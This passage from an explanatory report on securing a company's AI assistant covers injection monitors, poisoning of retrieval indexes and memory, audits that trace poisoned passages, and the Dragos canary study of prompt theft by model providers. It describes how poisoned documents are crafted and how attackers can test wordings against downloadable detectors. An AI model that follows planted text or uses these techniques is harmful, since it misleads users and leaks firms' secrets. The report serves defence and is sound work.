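Monitors are more useful when they check risky actions instead of messages, because there are far fewer of them. Suppose that Calder's million messages lead to 5,000 requests to send something to a new address, and that 20 of the 100 injections get as far as making such a request. A check that catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% would raise 18 true alerts and about 50 false ones. Roughly one alert in four would be real, compared with one in a hundred when a monitor with the same error rates checked every message. AgentWatcher's developers similarly recommend running it only before actions on a list of risky ones, mainly to save time.

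A monitor can also limit the number of attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each planted email has a 1% chance of working and the attacker sends 150. Without a monitor, the chance that at least one works is 78%. If a monitor catches half of the emails and Calder shuts the attacker out at the first alert, that chance falls to about 1%.

That depends on recognising the attacker. Someone who uses a new address for every email loses half the attempts but is never shut out, and still has a 53% chance of success. After a confirmed alert, Calder would do better to restrict the assistant, for example by requiring approval for everything it sends outside the firm until someone has found the source.

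Anyone can download Prompt Guard and several other detectors, so an attacker who guesses which one Calder uses can also test wordings on a private copy until one gets through, without setting off alarms at Calder. A check on actions is harder to test against in advance because it depends on Calder's own rules and on what Maya asked for.

Simple detectors still have some value against careless attackers. Most injections on public web pages come from a few dozen templates, which phrase rules can catch with little effort. Calder could use these rules to drop suspicious web pages automatically, since a mistake would lose only one search result, and its staff could then focus on blocked actions.

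### What logging costs in privacy

Monitoring means storing and sometimes reading what employees write. Maya's prompts could include a complaint about her manager or a question about an illness, and a reviewer checking an alert may see them. With 300 false alarms a day, a reviewer would read 300 texts by people who had done nothing wrong. A lower false-alarm rate therefore protects employees' privacy and saves the reviewer time. If another company runs the detector, that company also receives the text.

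Calder has to decide how long to keep the records. Disk space is hardly a concern, since 30,000 texts a day at four kilobytes each take up about 120 megabytes. The longer Calder keeps its prompts, the more a thief can steal at once, but deleting them early can destroy evidence. The poisoned file "Payment terms 2027" lay in the shared folder for three weeks before a question retrieved it, so with a two-week limit Calder would have lost the record of the session that created it.

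One compromise is to delete the full text after a few weeks and keep the fingerprints, sources, tool calls and outgoing addresses for longer. Calder could still find every answer that used a known malicious file, but it could no longer read what a deleted email had told the assistant to do. The remaining records would also need protection, because web addresses can contain stolen data.

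## Auditing answers for manipulation: experiments and methods

An injection monitor looks for text that gives a model instructions. A planted document can change an answer just by stating something false, and the monitor may miss it. So a firm also has to audit its assistant's answers and the sources they draw on.

### How an answer can change without a break-in

Suppose Calder's assistant starts telling staff that leaving the Brandt contract costs €90,000 instead of €40,000. Every login is genuine and every program runs normally. Someone could have altered any of these:

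| What someone altered | Whose answers change | How they could have done it |
|---|---|---|
| A document in the search index | Anyone whose question retrieves it | Saving a file in a shared folder |
| The system prompt | Everyone's | Getting write access to the place where the firm keeps it |
| The assistant's memory | One user's, or everyone's if staff share a memory | Getting the assistant to read text that it then saves |
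| A user's custom instructions | That user's | Logging in with a stolen session |

Custom instructions are preferences that a user writes once and the assistant adds to each conversation. IBM warns that a thief could manipulate outputs through a stolen account, and editing these instructions is one way to do it. Maya's assistant would keep following the thief's version even after Calder had shut the thief out.

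### How few planted documents it takes

A planted document can change an answer only if the search returns it and the model relies on it. In an early test, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), researchers planted five texts for each target question among about 2.7 million passages. The system gave the attackers' chosen answer 97% of the time. This result overstates the danger, because a system that retrieves five passages may retrieve only the attacker's texts.

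*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) cut the number of poisoned texts to one per question. The text repeats the question so that the search ranks it highly, then dismisses the true answer as outdated and gives a false one, such as the 19th for "What century do we live in?" In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose to try to corrupt the answers to related questions too.

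In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested the second version on four assistant designs, all using GPT-5-mini. The index held 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, and Korn kept 921 questions for which the search could find a correct passage. Each question had one planted document, either the crafted text or an ordinary passage that gave the wrong answer. The table counts only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted document.

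| Design | Crafted document succeeds | Ordinary wrong document succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten passages in a single prompt | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Ten copies of the model, one per passage, that debate | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| An agent that chooses its own searches | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| A program that works through about 2,600 passages in parts | 24.4% | 16.1% |

The debating system answered only 57% of questions correctly with no attack, so its row is the least reliable. The last design did best, but Korn can't say how much of that came from better reasoning and how much from having thousands of genuine passages to outweigh the planted one. Calder might have just one file about a small supplier, and if that file were planted, no genuine file would contradict it. Korn's choice of questions excludes this case.

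The assistants seldom pointed out the contradiction. With ten passages in one prompt, they did so while giving the right answer in at most 7.5% of responses to the crafted document. The true share is probably about half that, because the grading model over-counted such warnings.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote each planted document as a news update that states the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it, and names authorities who supposedly agree. The documents contain no instructions. One document per question succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. However, the four models were small, and so were the indexes, one of which held only 115 genuine passages. Success was lowest, at 61% to 63%, on the largest index, which had 9,139, though its questions were also of a different kind.

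Someone can manipulate a chatbot's answers through the public web without access to a firm's files. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a blog post praising his own hot dog eating. He had heard that this could be enough to change what chatbots tell other people, he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, according to Futurism, while Claude did not. The chatbots sometimes suggested that the post was a joke, so Germain added a line saying it wasn't satire, which seemed to help. This was a single test on a subject where few other pages would have contradicted him, but the same could be true of a buyer's question about a little-known warehouse firm.

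### False entries in memory

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested how long one planted text keeps affecting an agent that has a memory between conversations. They built 155 sequences of tasks in areas such as banking and office work. Each task began a fresh conversation, so only the memory carried over. The attacker added text to one tool result, usually in the first task, and then did nothing more. In one example, an email falsely states that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address.

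They repeated the test with five memory systems, using the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The figures below are for sequences within one area of work and use text that another AI model tuned for each memory system.

| Memory system | Planted text stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that followed it | Sequences with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
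| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |

Without tuning, the last column fell to between 15% and 46%. Graphiti always stored the tuned text but retrieved it least, apparently because its search returns short extracted facts without the conversation they came from. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), saving and retrieving a lot helps an agent with long tasks but also gives an attacker more chances. The study also found that defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

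Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because an agent that follows a planted instruction can save a record of having done so, and that record then looks like an established habit. Among the later tasks that retrieved planted material, 37% to 63% retrieved at least one entry that the agent had written or changed afterwards.

The attack is weaker when the memory already holds other conversations. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 48 harmless conversations and mixed tasks from all four areas, the planted text changed at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. With Memora, however, it still changed at least one task in 45% of the sequences.

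Earlier tests mostly used memories that held few other records. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) showed that one user can poison a memory shared by several users just by asking ordinary-looking questions. Its attack stored the false record more than 95% of the time and succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that those figures came largely from idealised settings, and the results with full memories suggest that this is right.

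### Companies that plant their own recommendations

Businesses already try this for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, intended to alter an assistant's memory. The reader clicks a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens their own assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If Maya clicked such a button on a warehouse firm's blog, her assistant might favour that firm when she asked for a comparison months later.

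All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy. Free software that generates the buttons helps explain why so many unrelated firms used nearly the same wording.

Microsoft counted attempts, but doesn't report how many people clicked or how many memories changed. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. The effect also varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. But the count covers only links sent by email, so it misses those that appeared only as buttons on web pages.

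A firm can check for this easily. Copilot lists its saved memories in the user's settings, where Maya can delete any she doesn't recognise. Calder's security team can search email and chat for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", then ask whoever clicked them to check their memories. The search would miss links that use other words, but checking the list would still reveal any memories they added.

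### What is known about Lilli's system prompts

McKinsey's Lilli is the best-known case of a system prompt that an outsider could reach, but the claim that an outsider could have rewritten its prompts comes only from CodeWall. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the flaw and says that an outside forensics firm helped investigate, but it doesn't mention the system prompts.

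The claim is plausible. The flaw was in an interface that saved users' searches, so the program behind it must have had permission to write to the database. But permission to add a search record doesn't prove permission to change a prompt, and CodeWall published no screenshots or test commands to settle this, as the commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) points out. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended the post before publication. That makes the account somewhat more credible, although Price is the only source for the proofreading.

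The size of the exposure is also disputed. SmarterX relays a Financial Times report in which a source close to McKinsey said the program had reached only the names of the 728,000 files, not the files themselves, which McKinsey stored elsewhere.

According to the commentary, a firm that logs changes to its database or keeps old versions of its prompts could notice a changed prompt, so CodeWall's warning that nobody would notice is too absolute.

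### Fingerprints and questions with known answers

The simplest way to notice a change to the system prompt is to compare fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short string that software computes from a text, and changing a single character of the text produces a different string. Calder would store the fingerprint of its approved system prompt and compare it every hour with the fingerprint of the prompt its software sends to the model. It should do the same for the list of tools and the model settings. It must keep the approved fingerprints outside the database that holds the prompts, or an intruder could replace both.

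Fingerprints work less well where changes are normal. Staff edit documents all day, and a planted file such as "Payment terms 2027" has no earlier version to compare it with. Users also edit their own custom instructions. Calder could message Maya whenever hers change, since she would know whether she had made the change.

Another check is to ask the assistant questions with known answers on a schedule. Calder might write 200 of them, including ones about the notice period and exit fee in the Brandt contract, and run them every night through the same index and system prompt that staff use. Some answers will be wrong even without an attacker. If 8% usually are, as in Korn's test without planted documents, about 16 will be wrong every night, so Calder should look for questions whose answers have changed. Asking each question several times helps to distinguish random errors from lasting changes.

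Each night's answers should be compared with the approved answers, not with the previous night's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe manipulation that distorts outputs gradually over many steps, so the change from one night to the next might be too small to notice. The bigger weakness is that the test can't detect a document that targets a question outside the 200 test questions.

The nightly test also doesn't check Maya's own memory or custom instructions, because it runs from a separate account. To check those, Calder can ask the same question from her account and from a clean one with the same permissions. If only the answer from her account recommends a particular warehouse firm, the cause is probably something saved in that account. A planted document or an altered system prompt would affect both accounts, so the comparison would show no difference.

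### Tracing an answer to its source

Once an answer looks wrong, Calder needs to know which passage produced it. Leave-one-out attribution removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the same answer becomes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets out the score for a passage as

score = log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages except this one)

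Suppose the model gives "€90,000" with probability 0.60 when it has every passage and 0.03 when one amendment is removed. The amendment's score is the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.03, or 3.0. Removing an irrelevant passage might lower the probability only to 0.57, for a score of 0.05. If Calder's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, Calder can repeat the question, leaving out one passage at a time, and see whether the figure changes.

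A high score shows only that a passage influenced the answer, since a genuine amendment would score just as high. An attacker can also defeat the method by planting the same false figure in two files. Removing either file leaves the other, so both score close to zero. To catch this, Calder would have to remove passages in groups.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a more thorough tracing tool. Given a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported, RAGOrigin ranks the indexed passages by similarity to the question and gives them to the model in groups of five, stopping when half the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores each passage on how closely it matches the question and how strongly it leads to the wrong answer, sorts the passages into two clusters, and treats the higher-scoring cluster as suspect.

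In the main tests, with nine attacks on five collections, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless passages and missed at most 1% of planted ones. After the researchers deleted the flagged passages, the attacks succeeded no more than about 1% of the time. Tracing took about two seconds on powerful hardware. An earlier tool, from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), asks a language model to judge each passage. On the same collections, it missed more than half of the planted passages in four of the nine attacks because instructions inside them misled the model.

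### Why checking citations is not enough

Maya checks answers herself by opening the clause the assistant cites. This catches an answer that misquotes its source, but not one based on a planted document, because that document does contain the false figure. To catch that, she would also have to check who saved the file and when, and compare the figure with the signed contract.

Citations also don't reliably show which passage the model used. An attacker can include a request not to mention the source, as in the EchoLeak email. Even without an attacker, a model may answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens by replacing a fact, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asking again. A model that repeats the original date can't have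 taken it from the passages. This happened with 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on which of six small models they used. The four largest of those models still cited a passage for 89% to 100% of such claims.

Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at distinguishing claims that came from a model's training from claims that came from the passages. With one model, it rated the claims from training as better supported. Leave-one-out attribution was only a little better. Given one claim of each kind, it told them apart correctly 54% to 67% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

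The substitution is a useful audit test for private facts, which a model is unlikely to have learned in training. Calder could change the Brandt fee to €55,000 in a test copy of the index and ask again. If the assistant still answers €90,000, the figure must come from somewhere else, such as another file or the assistant's memory. The test may become harder to run on stronger models, since the 14-billion-parameter model objected to the altered source in about a quarter of cases.

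### How many answers to review

Unlike all these checks, reviewing a random sample doesn't require a suspect answer or a list of questions. If a share p of all answers is manipulated, n randomly chosen answers are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one manipulated answer is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding one, n has to be about 3/p.

| Share of answers manipulated | Answers to review for 95% confidence | Time at two minutes each |
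|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every manipulated answer. A reviewer who spots only half of them needs twice the sample.

Random samples are a weak check for targeted attacks, which change very few answers. Suppose Calder's 600 staff get ten answers a day each, or 132,000 in a month of 22 working days, and a planted file changes the bank details in three of them. A random sample of 3,000 answers has a 7% chance of including at least one of the three. For a 95% chance, someone would have to read about 83,000.

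An attacker can make the effect even rarer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes planted passages that rank highly only when a signal chosen by the attacker appears, such as a particular name in the question. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies false memories that do nothing in the conversation that creates them and take effect in a later one, so a reviewer who reads the original conversation sees nothing wrong.

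Calder would do better to sample the answers that would cost it most if they were false. If 400 of the month's answers contain bank details or contract fees, one person could check them all in about 13 hours and would see all three. But Calder has to guess what an attacker wants, and the 400 wouldn't include a recommendation of a bad supplier.

### Telling manipulation from ordinary error

Assistants give many wrong answers even when nobody is attacking them. In Korn's test, three of the four designs got about 8% of questions wrong with no planted document. In Zhang, Xin and colleagues' tests, the share was 6% to 20%, depending on the collection. At 8%, a reviewer who read 3,000 answers would find about 240 ordinary mistakes. If an attacker had manipulated 0.1% of the answers, there would be three more wrong answers, and they might look no different from the rest.

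Current methods are better at finding the passage behind a wrong answer than at determining whether anyone meant to deceive. RAGOrigin's low error rates come from tests in which the researchers' own attacks caused every wrong answer. Its last step always divides the passages into two clusters, so it would flag some passages even if the model had made the mistake by itself. Korn's ordinary wrong document, which stands in for an outdated file or an honest mistake, still misled the simplest design about half the time. A persistent wrong answer with a clear source is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

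A passage should raise suspicion if it repeats a likely question word for word or insists that all other sources are out of date, though a genuine price update also says that the old price no longer applies. The file's history is better evidence. Calder has reason to treat the error as an attack if the account that saved the new Brandt fee belongs to someone who never handles contracts, or if it logged in that day from an unfamiliar address. The history will also show if a colleague in purchasing typed the wrong number.

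## Planted secrets: testing what outside model providers do with prompts

Once Maya's question leaves for the router, any company that handles it can copy it without changing the reply, so auditing the assistant's answers won't show Calder who else read the prompt. One way to find out is to plant canary secrets in prompts and watch whether anybody uses them.

Between July and November 2026, a team led by HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security firm Dragos, sent nearly two million prompts containing planted secrets to widely used AI services. The team found evidence that thieves had taken prompts from at least three hosting providers, that resellers had kept prompts and used the secrets in them, and that a Chinese AI laboratory had opened private web links.

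### How a planted secret identifies a leak

The secrets included working AWS keys, server passwords, private web addresses and names of private code repositories, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The AWS keys opened empty accounts that logged all activity. No legitimate system needed any of these secrets, and Dragos sent each one once, to one provider. If a key appeared in the AWS logs, Dragos could look up the prompt that contained it, along with the model, the router and the privacy setting.

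A prompt may pass through several companies, so one stolen key doesn't show which of them leaked it. Moore's team therefore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and recorded which routes led to a secret being used, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. If only the secrets sent through one reseller are used, the likely source is that reseller or a company that only it passes prompts to.

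Dragos also needed to know which companies were on each route. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the fullest secondary account, describes two methods. Each request contained the web address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own internet address and the time of the fetch. The team also sent slightly faulty requests to trigger error messages. Each company that passes an error message back tends to wrap it in its own, so the nested messages reveal the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

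### Theft from three hosting providers

The earliest breach began in mid-July. The largest involved a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Thieves took every request sent in those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the thieves copied requests as they arrived at the provider's servers.

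That is an inference from the pattern, and no provider has publicly confirmed it. If it is right, zero data retention could not have protected those prompts, because the setting covers what a provider stores after processing a request. Moore likewise says a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside. Some of the prompts stolen in the other two breaches had the setting turned on.

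Thieves tested some keys within hours. They searched the AWS accounts for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models in Amazon's Bedrock service, and tried to add new users to keep their access. They made tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Other thieves have been much faster with keys that were easier to find. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy web servers that offered fake AWS keys in files where programs often store them. Intruders took 53 keys over six days and tried them on Bedrock within ten seconds of each theft. Thieves who copy prompts must first find the keys in a large amount of text, which may explain some of the difference.

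One attacker appears to have had access to two of the providers at once, because someone on a single rented server used secrets sent to one alongside secrets sent to the other. On 1 November this attacker started using ARTEX, a hacking program that runs on a language model, but only to check that keys the attacker already held still worked.

None of the three providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them, so a provider's statement that it has had no incidents is weak evidence, even if the provider is honest. Dragos's prompts arrived alongside real customers' requests, which the thieves almost certainly copied too. Nobody has published an estimate of how many customer requests were stolen.

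### Resellers who kept the prompts

Resellers could collect other people's prompts without breaking into anything. Some marketplaces for model access send each request to the seller with the lowest price, so a low price was enough to attract prompts. On an open marketplace, some sellers offered the lowest price, turned on ordinary request logging, and kept the prompts they received.

People on what looked like home internet connections then used the planted secrets by hand, opening the links and guessing at login pages. One person, on a Mac in France, tried to take control of a server by typing in passwords from two prompts.

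Customers who avoided the marketplace could still have their prompts sent there. Dragos found a router that was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator told Dragos that it had stopped doing so.

In a separate test, researchers sent planted AWS credentials through 28 paid routers and 400 free ones, and 17 of the routers used them, according to the summary in ThreatCluster's *Malicious LLM Proxy Routers Compromise AI Security*. That 4% is a minimum for credential theft, because a router's operator can keep a key without trying it. Nine routers also inserted harmful commands. Most of the sample was free routers, so the 4% figure can't be applied to the established services that companies usually pay for.

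### The links that MiniMax opened

Dragos did not name the Chinese laboratory in its post. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that Moore later identified it to Reuters as MiniMax. Between July and October, someone or something opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to MiniMax's models. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked as "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the privacy settings gave no visible protection.

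The links were usually opened two to three days after the prompt was sent, from an internet connection in Singapore. This happened when American companies that resell MiniMax's models forwarded the prompts to MiniMax's cloud. Nobody opened the links when another company ran a MiniMax model on its own servers, so the cause is MiniMax's service rather than the model itself.

MiniMax confirmed much of this. It said a security system had collected web links from messages that reached it through other providers, stored them, and automatically opened some to check for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the practice. It also said it had found no evidence in the requests it examined that conversations had reached third parties.

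The regular delay and the single connection are consistent with an automatic check, and a provider can have good reasons to look for malicious links. But storing a link means storing part of the prompt. Suppose Maya pastes in a link that lets anyone who has it open the Brandt contract. A system that opens the link two days later receives the contract, although Maya asked only for a summary of one clause.

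The explanation doesn't cover everything Dragos saw. Twenty-four days after one prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters, so whoever posted the link must have had a stored copy. KBY Technologies takes that to be a copy of the whole prompt, but a copy of the link would have been enough, and MiniMax admits storing links. Staff investigating Dragos's complaint may have posted it to ask colleagues what it was. Even then, people could look up a customer's private link more than three weeks after the request.

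Moore's team also saw attempts to download private code repositories that prompts to MiniMax had mentioned. The attempts began after visits to the links appeared to stop on 22 October. It is unclear who made them or whether they obtained any code, and a program that checks web links would not obviously try to download repositories. MiniMax's statement did not address the attempts or the Feishu chat. The team also recorded unusual activity from the Moscow region, but could not establish that anyone there had opened the links.

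### What the router and the providers did

On 22 November OpenRouter, which many of the affected prompts could have passed through, said it had removed three providers. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each one provider's connection for one model. Some withdrawals were precautions, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, so 125 is not a count of leaks. OpenRouter notified customers who might be affected and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. An endpoint must now pass validation to regain the status, and OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to test providers continuously.

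Four companies have described incidents of their own.

| Company | What it disclosed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a GitHub credential, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model and obtained application credentials | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
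| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November |
| Atlas Cloud | Customers' data was potentially exposed after it reached MiniMax | No dates given |

The details for the first three come from ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, which names them as the providers OpenRouter removed. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* also names them, but both rely on one BleepingComputer article. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Dragos hasn't named the three providers it found breached, and neither company has said whether the two groups are the same. The identification is therefore unconfirmed, and a firm that used any of the four companies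 should check its own records.

Novita's and Atlas Cloud's accounts show how a customer can choose one company and have its requests sent to another. Atlas Cloud, which is based in the United States, had used MiniMax's data centres in Singapore so that customers' data would not be processed in China, but MiniMax still ran the servers. Atlas Cloud has stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and has warned customers who used the M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash models to treat any secret they submitted as exposed.

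Calder can replace a leaked key, but if someone reads a prompt containing the lowest fee it would accept from Brandt, Calder can't undo the disclosure.

### What the test can and cannot prove

A planted secret that gets used could in theory have leaked from Dragos's own records, but such a leak would probably have exposed secrets from every route, not just some.

The evidence for the three breaches is stronger than the evidence of bad intent at MiniMax. Logging in with a stolen key and then trying to create a new user is an attack, while a fetched link may come from an automatic safety check, which is MiniMax's explanation. However, MiniMax's links account for far more of the affected prompts to a single company's models.

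Dragos chose the routes, kept the logs and published the results, so outsiders depend on it for most of the detail. But several of the companies involved have supported parts of its account. MiniMax confirmed that it stored and opened links, Atlas Cloud said this matched its own findings, and OpenRouter removed providers.

An unused planted secret is weak evidence that a provider handles prompts properly. A thief may not have tried the secret yet, and someone can misuse a prompt without using the secret. A provider that broke its promise and kept prompts for training would have no need to log in to anyone's AWS account, nor would a competitor reading a prompt for its business content. Someone at an inference provider could read Maya's question about leaving the Brandt contract without setting off an alarm, because the valuable information is in the question.

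The results also don't show what share of the market leaks. The reported breaches concern hosting providers, and the worst behaviour by resellers was on a marketplace where sellers compete on price. Neither Cybernews nor The Standard reports how many providers Dragos tested, or any result for prompts sent directly to large American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. American companies do appear in the findings, but as hosts and resellers of other companies' models. Moore recommends dealing directly with a "first-tier" provider, which suggests confidence in the large ones, but no published result from this test shows that they are safe.

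Still, the affected part of the market is large. In October, the three models that processed the most text on OpenRouter were all Chinese.

### Choosing the route and removing secrets

By default, a router usually picks a provider from a pool, often the cheapest. Moore advises customers to choose providers themselves. To do this, Calder would set its router to send prompts only to named providers. The assistant may then stop working when those providers are down, and Calder would pay more for some requests.

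Besides the provider's name, Calder should ask whether the provider runs the model on its own servers or forwards requests to another company, since Novita's customers reached MiniMax through a mistake in Novita's routing. Calder should also test whether a privacy setting changes the route, for example by sending the same request with zero retention on and off and comparing which providers answer. If a provider that doesn't offer zero retention answers both, the router is ignoring the setting. The provider's contractual promises about retention matter too, but Moore's point is that a privacy setting binds only the first company to receive the prompt.

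Calder can also remove secrets before a prompt leaves. Many keys have a recognisable format, so software can find them, replace them with placeholders such as "KEY-1", and restore the real values if the placeholders appear in the reply. The filter has to run on Calder's side. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* passes on advice to switch on filtering where providers offer it, but a filter on the provider's servers would have come too late in October if thieves were copying requests as they arrived.

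Filters miss secrets that have no fixed format, such as the password "brandt-spring" or a sentence about a planned redundancy, because they look like ordinary text. Filters can recognise a private link, but the assistant may need to include it in the answer. Calder could replace company names and amounts with placeholders, but the model would then struggle to answer questions that depend on them, such as whether "AMOUNT-1" is a reasonable exit fee.

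### Planting one's own canaries

Firms can repeat Dragos's test on a small scale. Free services create canary keys in minutes and send an alert whenever one is used. Calder would put a different key into a test prompt for each provider, record the date and the settings, and send the prompts through the same router account that its assistant uses.

The number of canaries Calder needs depends on how many requests a thief copies and how many of the stolen keys the thief tries. If an intruder at a provider copied 10% of requests and tried one in five of the keys in them, each canary would have a 2% chance of being used. By the same formula as for sampling answers, Calder would then need about 150 canaries for a 95% chance of at least one alert. Timing matters as much as number. The thefts in late October covered only a few short periods. If an intruder copied everything for two hours on one day,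 a canary sent once a day would have a one-in-twelve chance of being copied, while two canaries would be copied if Calder sent one every hour.

A provider could also learn which prompts are tests, then treat those carefully and mishandle the rest. OpenRouter's continuous checks have the same risk. Dragos made its test prompts look normal, and Calder should base its own on real questions with the names changed.

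Keys make better canaries than links. Email scanners and chat programs open links automatically, so a link that has passed through Calder's own mail system may be opened even if no one stole it. A login with a planted key has almost no innocent explanation.

Calder can leave canaries in its own files as well as in test prompts. For example, it could put a fake AWS key in a folder that the assistant has no reason to read. The key would trigger an alert if the assistant read the file and sent it to a model, and someone along the route then tried the key. The same alert would follow if an infostealer took the file from a laptop and someone tried the key, so Calder would use a different key in each place to tell the two apart.

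Marked files can trigger a warning before a thief uses anything in them. Each contains a random string that appears in no genuine document. Software checks every prompt for these strings at the gateway through which Calder sends its requests, and blocks any prompt that contains one. This would catch an assistant following an injected instruction to copy a whole folder, or an employee pasting in a marked file. The check works only on exact copies, so it will probably miss a file that a model has summarised first. It also misses anything an employee enters into a chatbot on a home computer, because those prompts don't pass through the gateway.

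### Self-hosting and protected hardware

If Calder ran an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider or router would receive its prompts. Moore says this is the way to keep others from reading them, but that it is expensive. Nobody opened the links when other companies ran MiniMax's models themselves, which is some reassurance that Calder could use a model from a developer whose cloud service it doesn't trust.

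Calder would take on new risks in exchange. The open-weight models in Google DeepMind's tests followed planted instructions far more often than the best Gemini model, so Calder might reduce one kind of leak and make another more likely. It would also have to secure the servers, and many of the exposed AI servers found by internet scans had no login.

Running only the router is cheaper and removes one outside company, but prompts still go to the providers, and Calder has to keep the router's software secure. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a flaw in LiteLLM that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to a server the user chose. This is one of eleven recorded flaws, none of which is listed as affecting version 1.97.0 or later.

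Protected hardware, also called confidential computing, lets a customer use someone else's machine without giving its owner the prompt. The processor encrypts a program's memory, so the machine's administrator sees only scrambled data. The chip also computes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a key built in during manufacture, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Calder's software would check the signature and confirm that the fingerprint matches approved code before sending the prompt, encrypted so that only the protected program could read it.

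The approach could have prevented the kind of theft that Dragos inferred, because a copy taken at the provider's entry point would be unreadable. That holds only if the prompt stays encrypted all the way from Calder to the protected program, which it does not if a router decrypts it on the way.

Attestation identifies the code, but somebody has to judge whether that code is safe. A program that logs every prompt, or has a flaw that lets an intruder in, can still produce a valid attestation. Calder would need published source code, a way to confirm that it produces the attested fingerprint, and someone able to review it after each update. It would also rely on the chip's manufacturer and on the chip's resistance to attack by anyone with physical access to the machine.

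Phala sells hosting on this kind of hardware, and its October incident is a reason for caution. If the server that the attacker took over was protected, the protection did not keep the application's credentials safe. If the server was unprotected, customers who checked the attestation before each request would have noticed, but those who relied on the provider's description would not.

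## What staff and agents send to outside models: traffic records and surveys

Dragos planted fake secrets in prompts to find out where they went. Staff also put real secrets in prompts, without meaning any harm, and firms that sell monitoring software have tried to count how often this happens.

### Samsung in 2023

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched, Samsung found that employees had given the chatbot confidential material. TweakTown describes three cases. One employee submitted source code from a confidential database and asked ChatGPT to check it for errors, another asked it to optimise code, and a third asked it to turn a recorded internal meeting into minutes.

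On 1 May Samsung told staff in one of its biggest divisions to stop using AI tools like ChatGPT. In its memo, Samsung was concerned that data on outside servers is hard to retrieve or delete and could be shown to other users, according to The Japan Times (2023). In a company survey in April, 65% of respondents called these services a security risk. International Business Times' *Samsung bans use of AI tools like ChatGPT over security concerns* reports that the ban covered company computers, tablets and phones, and Samsung's internal networks. Fortune (2023) adds that Samsung threatened to dismiss people who broke the rules, and later described the ban as temporary. Samsung wanted time to build a secure way of using the tools.

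### What the monitoring products see

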